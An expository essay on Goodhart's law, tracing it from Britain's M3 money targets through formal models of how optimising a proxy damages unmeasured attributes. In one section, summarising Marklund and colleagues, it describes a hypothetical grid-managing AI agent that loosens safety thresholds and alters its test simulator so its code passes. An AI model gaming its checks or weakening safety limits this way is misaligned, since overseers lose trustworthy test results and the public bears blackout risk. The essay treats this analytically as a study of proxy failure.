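# Goodhart's law and the late discovery of harm: what happens to things a system does not measure

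## Goodhart's law and the claim about unnoticed harm

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote the original version in 1975 about control of the money supply, and people now apply it to schools, hospitals, companies and artificial intelligence. Some writers on technology go further and argue that when a system pushes a single number upwards, the things the number leaves out get worse, and nobody notices until the number itself begins to fall. They argue that this is why societies have been slow to recognise some of technology's harms.

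Suppose that a government judges a school only on its pupils' test scores in reading and arithmetic. The government and the parents really want a good education, which is the *true objective*. Like most true objectives, it has more parts than any test records. The scores are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a person, organisation or machine tries to raise in place of what is really wanted. Music is an *unmeasured attribute* because it matters to a good education but does not enter the scores. If the head teacher drops music to make room for more arithmetic, the loss is a *side effect*, meaning a change in an unmeasured attribute that comes from raising the proxy. It is also an *externality*, because it harms the pupils rather than the head teacher who made the decision. If the extra lessons exhaust the staff and some of them resign, that is also a side effect, but one that the school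 bears itself. A teacher who secretly corrects the pupils' answers after the test is *gaming* the scores, which means raising the reported number without doing what the number was meant to record.

### The British money-supply targets

In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money people would want to hold. Data from the 1960s suggested that they could, both for narrow money and for M3, a broad total of cash and bank deposits. M3 therefore looked like a usable proxy for the growth of incomes and prices, which the Bank could not steer directly. In 1971 the government abolished its limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates to control M3 instead. For 1972/73 the Bank and the Treasury agreed on an unpublished target of 20 per cent growth, the figure that the Bank's equations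 implied. According to the historian Duncan Needham, in *The 1981 Budget*, M3 grew by 27 per cent that year and by 25 per cent the next, when the ceiling was 15 per cent. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, blames much of the failure on the reform. Once free of the old controls, banks bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably take out a loan, put the money straight back into a bank and make a profit. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and he noticed that the equation for the central bank's preferred monetary total almost always failed worst. At a conference in Australia in 1975 he turned this into what he calls "a jocular footnote": "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

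Despite the footnote, British governments published monetary targets from July 1976, and in March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's ministers made them the centre of economic policy. Their *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* set a range of 7 to 11 per cent for the growth of sterling M3 in 1980–81, falling to about 6 per cent by 1983–84. Goodhart was among the Bank officials who warned that the link between M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for this. Growth in the first year overshot the range by about eight percentage points. Figures in Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, put sterling M3 in September 1980 at 18.1 per cent above its level a year earlier, but M1, the narrow total, at only 3.9 per cent above, so M3 gave officials reason to tighten policy while M1 gave them reason to loosen it. In October 1986 the Bank's governor reviewed the record in a lecture, the Bank of England's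 *Financial change and broad money*. The authorities had met only two of the last six annual targets, one of them after raising the range. Yet inflation had fallen from a peak of 21.9 per cent in May 1980 to about 3 per cent. The ratio of national income to broad money had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, but since 1980 it had fallen by 4 per cent a year. M3 grew by 19 per cent in 1986–87 against a range of 11 to 15, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1987), and the government set no target for broad money the following year. Britain then based policy on the exchange rate and later, as the Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework* (1997) describes, on a target for inflation itself.

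### Later wordings, and an objection to them

The version that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability, and she had examinations in mind. The more a good result is expected, the less it distinguishes between candidates. Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities, M3 and incomes, which officials hoped to exploit, whereas Strathern's sentence applies to any single measure and drops his qualifier "tend to".

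Campbell's law may be older than either. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, gave it its usual form in 1976, and versions of it go back to 1969. He predicted that any social indicator officials use for decisions will come under "corruption pressures" and become apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School tests were one of his examples. He thought test scores were useful signs of achievement while teachers aimed at general competence, but that once the scores became the goal, they would lose that value and the teaching would suffer too. Of the three, only Campbell included harm to the activity in his law. Goodhart's law would hold even if the collapse of a regularity hurt nobody, so a claim about damage to unmeasured things owes more to Campbell.

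Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that the popular version of the law has turned a technical point into a complaint about targets in general. Room temperature is both the measure and the target for a thermostat, and it remains a good measure. A health service that wants to eliminate smallpox can go on counting infections to track its progress. Davies reads Goodhart as making a narrower point about proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system, and he concludes that one should aim at the thing one cares about, not at something one believes is related to it. (He names the wrong money total, M0, but this doesn't affect his argument.) Goodhart's own record supports this reading, since he opposed a rigid rule based on M3 but saw a use for published forecasts of how fast money should grow.

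Davies is right about what Goodhart meant, but his smallpox example does not answer Campbell. If a country moved all its nurses from measles to smallpox, its count of smallpox infections would stay accurate, but children with measles would lose their nurses.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

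In the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, so selecting the highest values of M selects large errors along with large values of G. Suppose that ability and luck contribute equally to the spread of test scores, and that both follow a bell curve. Pupils who score 20 points above the average are then, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. This happens with every inexact measure. It is more disappointing than harmful, because these pupils are still better than average as a group.

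The *extremal* mechanism occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was designed for, so its highest readings go with more storm damage than one would expect from the pattern at ordinary speeds.

With the *causal* mechanism, the intervention changes the relationship, which can happen even if the person intervening understood it correctly beforehand. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind speed records to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

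The *adversarial* mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it, which left more snakes than before.

These mechanisms often occur together, and they seem to have done so in Britain. The 1971 reform introduced the control of M3 and at the same time changed how banks competed, which fits the causal type. From the end of 1973 the authorities tried at intervals to hold M3 down by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by moving lending through foreign branches and the commercial bill market, where it did not count towards M3. Needham writes that the officials who designed the penalty knew its effect on the figures was cosmetic. The banks' response is an example of the adversarial type and also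 of gaming, though the banks were keeping a number low instead of pushing it up.

### Why side effects are a separate matter

The school in the earlier example could drop music even if its arithmetic test were excellent and nobody gamed it. The scores would still predict what pupils can do with numbers as well as they ever did, and the loss of music would be only a side effect. Scores can also become worthless without any effect on the music lessons, as when a teacher alters answer sheets.

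However, if "the goal" means the whole of education, music included, then scores that rise while education gets worse do fit the definition of a Goodhart effect. Whether a side effect counts as one depends on how much the speaker includes in the goal. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes between two kinds of proxy. A subset proxy records some of the things that matter and omits others, as the arithmetic scores do. A correlated proxy, such as M3, records something that nobody wants for its own sake but that people hope will move together with something they do want. The main danger with a correlated proxy is that the correlation fails, whereas a subset proxy can remain accurate indefinitely while the things it omits decline. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research improves at first, but later the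 staff publish many variations on the same paper. The publication count remains correct while originality, which it never included, declines.

Pursuing the M3 target had side effects besides breaking the correlation. In November 1979 the government raised interest rates to 17 per cent to get money growth under control. The pound climbed, exporters lost business, and manufacturing output shrank by 15 per cent in the recession that followed. Needham puts most of the blame on monetary policy, although the price of oil and a switch in taxation also played a part. Fforde, writing from inside the Bank in *Setting monetary objectives* (1982), judged that pressing on until M3 met its target would have risked severe and immediate consequences for the real economy. The attempt to hit the target was doing damage even though M3 kept missing its range, so *overoptimisation*, which means raising a proxy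 past the point at which the true objective starts to fall, is too simple a description of what went wrong.

### The claim in three parts

The claim about unnoticed harm has three parts, and a reader may accept one and still reject the next.

The *damage claim* is that optimising a proxy harms unmeasured attributes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known short statement of it in a 2014 contribution to the website Edge, which Neth quotes. Russell considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable. One reason is that measured and unmeasured attributes compete for resources. Music lessons do nothing for the school's arithmetic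 scores, so a head teacher who cares only about the scores will keep taking hours from music until none are left.

Russell was careful to write "often", because a variable that does not compete with the objective for anything may stay where it was. And an extreme value does harm only if it is extreme in a bad direction.

The *visibility claim* is that the harm goes unnoticed or uncounted until it lowers the proxy. Nothing in Russell's remark supports this. He likens the outcome to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, and Midas discovers his mistake as soon as he tries to eat. A harm stays out of sight only if nobody keeps an *independent measure*, a gauge of the harm that does not derive from the proxy. Parents who hear that the school choir has closed have a rough gauge of this kind, but what they know may never reach the government's figures, so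 a harm can be noticed and still go uncounted. The harm may also never lower the proxy. If exhausted teachers resign, the scores will probably drop in the end and the school will find out, but the scores may never drop because the music stops. This possibility is related to the AI researcher John Wentworth's argument about feedback that fails.

The *lateness claim* is that damage and poor visibility together explain why people recognise some harms of technology late. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, has made a similar argument. The lateness claim has to meet a higher standard of evidence because it is about causes. People can also recognise a harm late because it takes decades to develop, or because a company concealed what it knew. A history might therefore contain a proxy, damage and a long delay without supporting the lateness claim.

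The word "recognise" also covers three separate events: someone notices a harm, those responsible acknowledge it, and someone acts on it. These are sometimes years apart and do not always come in that order. In October 1980 the chemical company ICI warned that it was about to announce its worst results since 1930. In November the Chancellor cut interest rates from 16 to 14 per cent, although M3 was growing far too fast for the official strategy to justify any cut. Acknowledgement came later, and it was grudging. When the economist Jürg Niehans reported in January 1981 that tight money was the cause of the high pound, Thatcher's adviser Alan Walters recorded her reaction in his diary: "NO ONE must know about it". A historian could date the recognition of this harm to any of these moments, or to the governor's lecture almost six years later.

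The same episode counts against the visibility claim. Businesses noticed the damage within months from their own accounts, while M3, the official proxy, was pointing in the opposite direction. This is only one case, and the harm was easy to notice. ICI was large, routinely measured its losses and had the prime minister's attention, whereas people who suffer a slow or scattered harm have none of these advantages.

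Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim. A mathematical model can prove that damage follows from certain assumptions, but not that any real school or firm satisfies them. Experiments on people can isolate the effect of a target, because the experimenter decides who gets one, but they usually involve short periods and small stakes. Production records from breeding, forestry and fishing cover enough years for slow damage to appear, but they often lack a comparison with similar animals, woods or waters that nobody managed for the same number. Reports on organisations can establish who knew what and when, but investigators tend to write them after something has gone wrong, so they leave out organisations that pursued the same number without mishap. With AI systems, researchers can repeat a training run and track the proxy alongside a separate estimate of the true objective,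 which gives them unusually direct evidence of damage but very little evidence of how long a society takes to respond. The only evidence of that comes from dated histories of harmful technologies. These show the delay directly, but each case happened only once, usually with several possible reasons for the delay.

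## Mathematical models of damage to what is not measured

Russell's remark about unconstrained variables going to extreme values was informal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of it in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and derived a condition under which the result is bad for whoever chose the proxy. Several later papers on the damage claim build on their model or dispute it.

### A model with a limited budget

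In the model, a machine changes the world on a person's behalf. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. For a school, these might be arithmetic, reading, music and staff health. More of any attribute is better if the rest stay the same, and each has a lower bound. The *true utility* of a state combines all the attributes into a single number that represents the person's true objective. The person cannot write out the full formula, so they give the machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

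Every attribute also uses up part of a fixed budget, which might be money, teaching hours or space on a screen, so the machine cannot raise everything at once. It changes the world gradually, by any route that stays within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles down, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lower bound. Suppose that the school's scores are as high as the budget allows and that the school still has an hour of music. If the school cut a few minutes of music, its scores would not change, because music does not enter them, and it would be using less than its budget. It could then raise its scores by putting the spare minutes into arithmetic, which contradicts the assumption that they were already as high as the budget allowed. The same argument works for any unmeasured attribute above its lower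 bound.

The argument holds only if less music makes room for more arithmetic. It would fail if a volunteer ran the choir at no cost to the school, or if music helped pupils to count. It also fails for the exhausted teachers, at least beyond a certain point, because worn-out staff teach fewer good lessons. Theorem 1 therefore covers attributes that compete with the proxy for resources, not attributes that support it.

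This does not show that the person is worse off either, since the gain in arithmetic might be worth the loss of music. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. Ignoring the lower bounds for the moment, take all the states that the available resources allow and that are at least as good as some level *u*. This set must be *compact* for every choice of *u*, which means that it contains its own edges and does not run off to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either beyond the available resources or worse than *u*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every level *u* and every unmeasured attribute, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to *u* or below when that attribute's lower bound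 is low enough.

The reasoning resembles the first proof. Because the set is compact, some state in it has the maximum proxy value. If an unmeasured attribute can still go lower from there, the machine can trade it for more of a measured one. The proxy value then exceeds that of any state as good as *u*, so from that point on true utility is below *u*. They show that diminishing returns are enough for this condition to hold, given some technical assumptions. Each further unit of an attribute must bring less benefit for the resources it uses, with that benefit shrinking towards zero.

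Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four numbers, and their squares may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the proxy because these are harder to measure than revenue. The machine then ends with about 7.1 on each measured attribute and zero on the others, a total of about 14. In the runs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

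### An example with two attributes

Neth gives a smaller example in which only two things matter, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, so each extra unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

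Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget. A machine that wastes nothing will first spend the spare 4 units on *x* and then begin to reduce *y*.

| Stage | *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare budget spent on *x* | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of *y* given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

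True utility rises by more than half a unit and then falls by over two. The later trades are much worse than the earlier ones. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, but the machine still makes the trade because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

If the world starts at (2, 2), it uses only 8 of its 20 units of budget. The machine can raise *x* to 4 before it has to reduce *y*, which takes true utility from 4 to 6. It then continues to the same final state as before, where true utility is 4.25. This drop from the peak is again overoptimisation, but the world still ends slightly better off than it began. Whether pursuing a proxy to the limit does net harm depends on how good the starting state was.

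### When the end is worse than the beginning

Neth uses the example that starts at (2, 2) to object to Theorem 2. The compactness condition holds there, but the machine does no net harm because beauty cannot fall below 0, which is not low enough for a net loss. The theorem guarantees a loss only if the lower bounds are sufficiently low, and nothing guarantees that they are. A school cannot cut music below zero hours, and many parents would regret that loss but could tolerate it. The minimum for a patient's health or a bank's solvency is much worse, so the assumption that the bounds are low enough is more plausible in those cases.

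He also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than 0, then every feasible state is at least as good as 0, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the lower bounds are ignored. But a limit on how bad things can get does not make a proxy safe. Neth maps the utilities in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The best state stays the same, and the machine still ends at the same worse state. The compactness condition now fails, even though the problem it was supposed to explain remains.

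Some condition is necessary, because pursuing an incomplete proxy is sometimes right. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* counts the same toward the limit as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much utility, so a fully informed person would also drive *x* to its lower bound.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every state with the highest true utility the budget allows has some unmeasured attribute above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the state that maximizes the proxy then cannot be the best state. The requirement is modest, and Neth supports it by analogy with bargaining, where a fair division of resources would give something to at least one of the people absent from the table. It holds from either start in the example with a budget of 20. The example also shows its weakness, because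 the requirement can hold even when optimizing the proxy has improved the existing world, and falling short of the best possible world is then a poor reason to complain about the proxy.

*Actual Balance* requires that some unmeasured attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy as far as possible leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not satisfy it.

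Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because there is usually some reason for the way things are. That seems fair for institutions that people have adjusted over a long time, but less so for a clinic where half the staff have nothing to do. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the proof from Theorem 1 takes one line. It is mainly useful for giving people a definite question to ask, such as whether parents would prefer the present school to the best arithmetic school the budget could buy, if that school had no music. If so, the damage claim holds for a proxy that someone pursues to the limit.

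Few people pursue one that far. Neth acknowledges that all these results concern the long run. They do not show how fast unmeasured attributes decline, and he says that finding that out would require further assumptions about how the optimisation proceeds.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Including every attribute in a proxy does not remove the danger, because the proxy can still weight them wrongly. A state is efficient if nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy which increases with every attribute can have its optimum at any efficient state, including the one that people like least. For example, a machine that runs a restaurant can end up buying the cheapest ingredients and sacrificing customer satisfaction entirely, even if its proxy rewards both satisfaction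 and the number of meals served. The proof applies to bounded utilities, so it avoids Neth's objection to Theorem 2.

They prove that harmful proxies exist, but say explicitly that they have not shown them to be likely. In Neth's two-attribute example, at least, omitting an attribute is much worse than misjudging its weight by a factor of two. If the proxy is 2*x* + *y*, which counts happiness at twice its real worth, the machine stops at about (3.74, 2.74). True utility there is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible. The machine would not give up beauty altogether until the proxy counted happiness at nineteen times the worth of beauty.

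Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a proxy safe. They also assume that utility lies between −1 and 1. They imagine a software agent that manages an energy grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages fall but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. It also games the tests by altering the simulator so that its code will pass. A designer could forbid both behaviours once someone had thought of them, but there are too many other possibilities to list.

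Their theorem expresses this as a minimum amount of information. A designer must convey enough to identify an acceptable outcome, and then do the same for a great many alternatives, because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable. They think this could come to millions or billions of terabytes for a software agent. The estimate depends heavily on their assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who has learned that a blackout in one city is bad can guess that it would be bad in the next. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that share the same value, and argue that the requirement stays enormous. But they still assume that knowing the value of one cluster doesn't help predict the value of the rest, so the figure is more useful as a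 warning about unfamiliar outcomes than as an estimate for familiar ones.

### Errors with long tails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a different model for correlated proxies such as M3. In this model, a score equals the goal plus an error, and someone selects the candidates with the highest scores. The paper shows that the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. Most of its results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

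If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, candidates with higher scores are still better on average, as in the regressional mechanism. The correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

The result is different when errors follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If a clerk occasionally types an extra zero in a list of test scores, a school that admits the top half of the list will still do well, but one that admits only the top few names will get pupils whose scores were mistyped, and who are no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, stricter selection first raises the average quality of the chosen candidates and then lowers it. As selection becomes stricter still,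 average quality approaches what it would be with no selection.

Along the way, the correlation between score and true quality among the top candidates can become negative. Suppose the pass mark is 100. A candidate whose true quality is 90 needs an error of 10 to pass, and one whose quality is 50 needs an error of 50. If errors follow a power law, those that exceed a threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. The weaker candidate, if he passes, therefore tends to exceed the pass mark by about five times as much as the stronger one, so among those who pass, worse candidates tend to have higher scores.

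El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to be much more selective than choosing the top half of candidates. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not always apply when the goal also follows a power law, so that some candidates are extraordinary. The result then depends on which has the thicker tail, the goal or the errors. If the errors have the thinner tail, the score remains an excellent guide. In one case where the errors had the thicker tail, harm began only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

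El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users become attached to whatever they have already seen. The measure used correct values for what users really liked but too low a value for how quickly they became attached. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986. This is one artificial case, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider it compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the algorithm with the highest score on a measure can do badly on the goal even when the two are strongly correlated.

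Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They also redefine the terms, so the same situation can have different labels in this paper and the 2024 one. The 2024 paper bases its labels on the correlation among the top candidates. Goodhart's law is *weak* when further optimisation is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. The 2025 paper bases them on what finally happens to the goal. The law is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still goes to its maximum, *weak* if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and *strong* if the goal goes to its minimum.

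| Goal and error | The goal as selection gets stricter | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow bell curves | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Goal has a maximum, errors have an exponential tail | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal has a maximum, errors follow a power law | Rises, then returns to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Very large errors are commonest where the goal is lowest | Can go to its worst possible value | Infinite | Strong |

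The outcome in the last row is the most serious, and it cannot occur if the error is independent of the goal. If the worst schools have the strongest reason to cheat, their scores will be the most inflated, and a government that rewards the highest scores will end up rewarding those schools. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi work out, the goal collapses faster when the errors have a thinner tail. With bell curves, they find that dependence does not change the kind of result, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

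Neth's two-attribute example shows that harm does not require long tails. The proxy is happiness, *x*, and the goal is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*, so the error is −*y*, which never exceeds 0 and has no long tail. The harm arises because the budget links the two attributes, and the states with the most happiness have no beauty left. Checking a proxy for rare, extreme errors and finding none would therefore give no protection against side effects of this kind.

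### Remedies, and what someone would have to measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to forbid the machine to change anything that the proxy omits, so that any rise in the proxy is a real improvement. In Neth's example, a machine that starts at (3, 3) and must leave beauty unchanged stops at 6.58, within 1 per cent of the best possible. But enforcing the rule requires someone to check whether beauty has changed, and the designers chose happiness as the proxy because they could not measure beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect the rule to be hard to apply to a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

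Their other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals the person checks the state of the world and either issues a new proxy or switches the machine off. The new proxy contains the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in true utility for each extra unit of budget spent on an attribute. If music has become so scarce that another hour of it would do more good than another hour of arithmetic, the person includes music in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round improves the state of the world until the highest sensitivities are equal, provided that the machine wastes nothing and does not change the world too much between checks. They get a process that converges on the best possible state by combining these updates with the ban on changing other attributes, and pairing the most sensitive attributes with the least sensitive.

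Neth replies that this requires someone to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy from time to time can help, and he also gives a way to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. In his example, the proxy's optimum falls about 2.4 short of the best state, so finding and pursuing the true objective is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than that. However, someone who cannot measure the true objective will also have trouble estimating the shortfall.

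Combining several proxies is less demanding. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest it because separate errors tend to cancel out. If pupils who score 20 points above the mean on one test are typically 10 points above it in ability, those who average 20 points above it on two tests with independent luck will typically be about 13 points above it in ability. Combining proxies does not help with what they all omit. Ten arithmetic tests contain no more information about music than one does, and Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

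The remaining option is to stop optimising early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a designer can convey about the true objective, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will improve on the starting point, provided that the options which look equally good at the start are not all equally good in fact. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Cross and colleagues favour a related idea, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the highest. Neither result specifies where to set the limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know this in advance, because it depends on how the proxy and the goal differ at extremes that no one has yet observed. They also regard the harmful form of the law as the likely default for general-purpose AI. The theorems do not establish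 this, since they give harmless results for some distributions and harmful ones for others.

It may still be possible to find the limit during optimisation. Neth suggests letting the optimisation run until true utility starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a measurement of every attribute. In his example, a machine that starts at (3, 3) should stop as soon as beauty begins to decline, but the proxy doesn't show when this happens, because happiness keeps rising until the end. The person has to watch something else, and Neth admits that this is hard when the effects arrive late or when a decline has other causes, as the British recession of 1980 partly did.

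### No observer in the models

These models address whether what is not measured gets damaged, not why the damage is discovered late. They contain attributes, a budget, errors and candidates, but no observer who could fail to notice the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme for updating the proxy comes closest to including one, since in it a person sees the whole state of the world at every interval. But the scheme assumes this full view and fixes the length of the interval in advance, so it cannot explain why anyone would look too late.

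The assumption behind Theorem 1 raises another problem for the visibility claim. If cutting an unmeasured attribute always frees resources for a measured one, the damage can only help the proxy. A school in this model could lose its music and its teachers' health without its scores ever falling, so the point at which the damage is supposed to become visible would never come.

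## Why damage can leave the measured number unchanged

The visibility claim describes a harm that has no effect on the proxy for some time and then lowers it. Damage to the teachers' health fits this description, unlike the loss of music. A school can wear its teachers down for years before enough of them fall ill or resign to affect the results. The claim therefore depends on things like the teachers' health, which affect the proxy only once they become scarce.

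### Constraints that cost nothing until they bind

In economics, a constraint's *shadow price* is how much the best achievable result would improve if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Joel Sobel's *Linear Programming Notes VI* gives the example of a cafeteria manager who wants the cheapest menu that supplies enough of every nutrient. Suppose that every food contains as much vitamin E as vitamin C, but people need only half as much E. A menu with just enough vitamin C then has twice the vitamin E that anyone needs. The manager might pay for a vitamin C pill but would pay nothing for a vitamin E pill, so the shadow price of the vitamin E requirement is zero. Only a constraint that *binds*, meaning one with no room to spare at the best solution, can have a shadow price above zero.

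The price is zero whether the surplus is large or almost gone. If the manager gradually switched to foods with less vitamin E, the price would stay at zero until the surplus had disappeared, so the manager could not use it to foresee a shortage. Similarly, as long as enough teachers are well enough to teach, a head teacher who cares only about this year's scores has no reason to give them a little more rest, because it would not raise those scores.

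### A stock that runs down

Suppose farmers irrigate their fields from an underground store that holds 100 units of water. Each year rain adds 2 units and the farmers pump out 5, so the store loses 3 units a year and falls to 40 after 20 years. All their wells reach the water as long as at least 40 units remain, so throughout those 20 years the harvest, which is the farmers' proxy, is as good as it would be with a full store.

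If the farmers pump 8 units a year instead, the store loses 6 a year and the harvest begins to fall after 10 years. They use only 60 per cent more water, but the time to the first warning halves, because it depends on how much their pumping exceeds the 2 units that rain puts back each year.

| Yearly use | Yearly loss | Years until the harvest falls | Stock left if use continues for 5 more years | Cut in use needed to stop the decline |
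|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 120 | 37.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 60% |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 75% |

Heavier use brings the warning sooner here, but it leaves the farmers less time to respond and forces them to make a larger cut. If they take five years to agree on what to do, those who pump 2.5 units a year will hardly be affected by the delay, but those who pump 8 will have lost three quarters of the water left when the warning came.

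The value of the stored water also depends on how far ahead the farmers look. Farmers who know the size of the store and the level at which wells fail can work out that each unit left in the ground postpones the first bad harvest, by four months when they pump 5 units a year. If they plan for 30 years, that water is worth something to them from the start, but if they plan for only 10, it is worth nothing, because the bad harvests begin in year 20. Farmers who optimised the harvest over a long enough period, with full information, would look after the water, so the neglect comes from a short horizon or from not knowing about the threshold.

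Real stocks are more complicated. The rate at which fish replace themselves depends on how many are left, and output may decline gradually instead of holding steady up to a threshold. A gradual decline gives an earlier signal, but people have to tell it apart from ordinary variation. Farmers whose harvests vary by a tenth with the weather could easily miss a fall of half a per cent a year.

### Holding one number steady while another grows

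The farmers do nothing to conceal the falling water. They could lower a weighted rope into a well and see how deep it is. Control engineers study a worse case, in which the action that keeps one number steady is also what makes the hidden quantity grow. A minimal version has two equations:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = −u

Here x₁ is the output, which people watch and want to keep at zero, and x₂ is a quantity nobody watches. The control, u, is whatever the controller can adjust. Setting u = −x₂ makes the right-hand side of the first equation zero, so the output does not change. The second equation then becomes dx₂/dt = x₂, so x₂ grows as eᵗ.

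The same equations describe a borrower who pays the interest on a debt by taking out new loans. Let x₂ be the debt and x₁ the shortfall in the borrower's bank account, both in millions of pounds, and let −u be the rate of new borrowing. Interest adds to the shortfall, while new loans reduce it but add to the debt. If time is in decades, the interest rate is 10 per cent a year.

Suppose the debt starts at £10,000, so that x₂ = 0.01, and lenders will advance at most £1 million a year, which limits u to a size of 10. The borrower can cover the interest with new loans until the debt reaches £10 million, at t = ln(1000) ≈ 6.9, or about 69 years. The bank account shows nothing unusual during that time. If the borrower then keeps borrowing the maximum, ten years later the account is £5 million short and the debt has doubled to £20 million.

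If the borrower had taken no new loans, and no interest had been charged on the arrears, the debt would have stayed at £10,000. The account would have been visibly short, by £1,000 after the first year and £69,000 after 69 years. Borrowing to keep the account at zero replaced that shortfall with a much larger debt that the balance didn't show.

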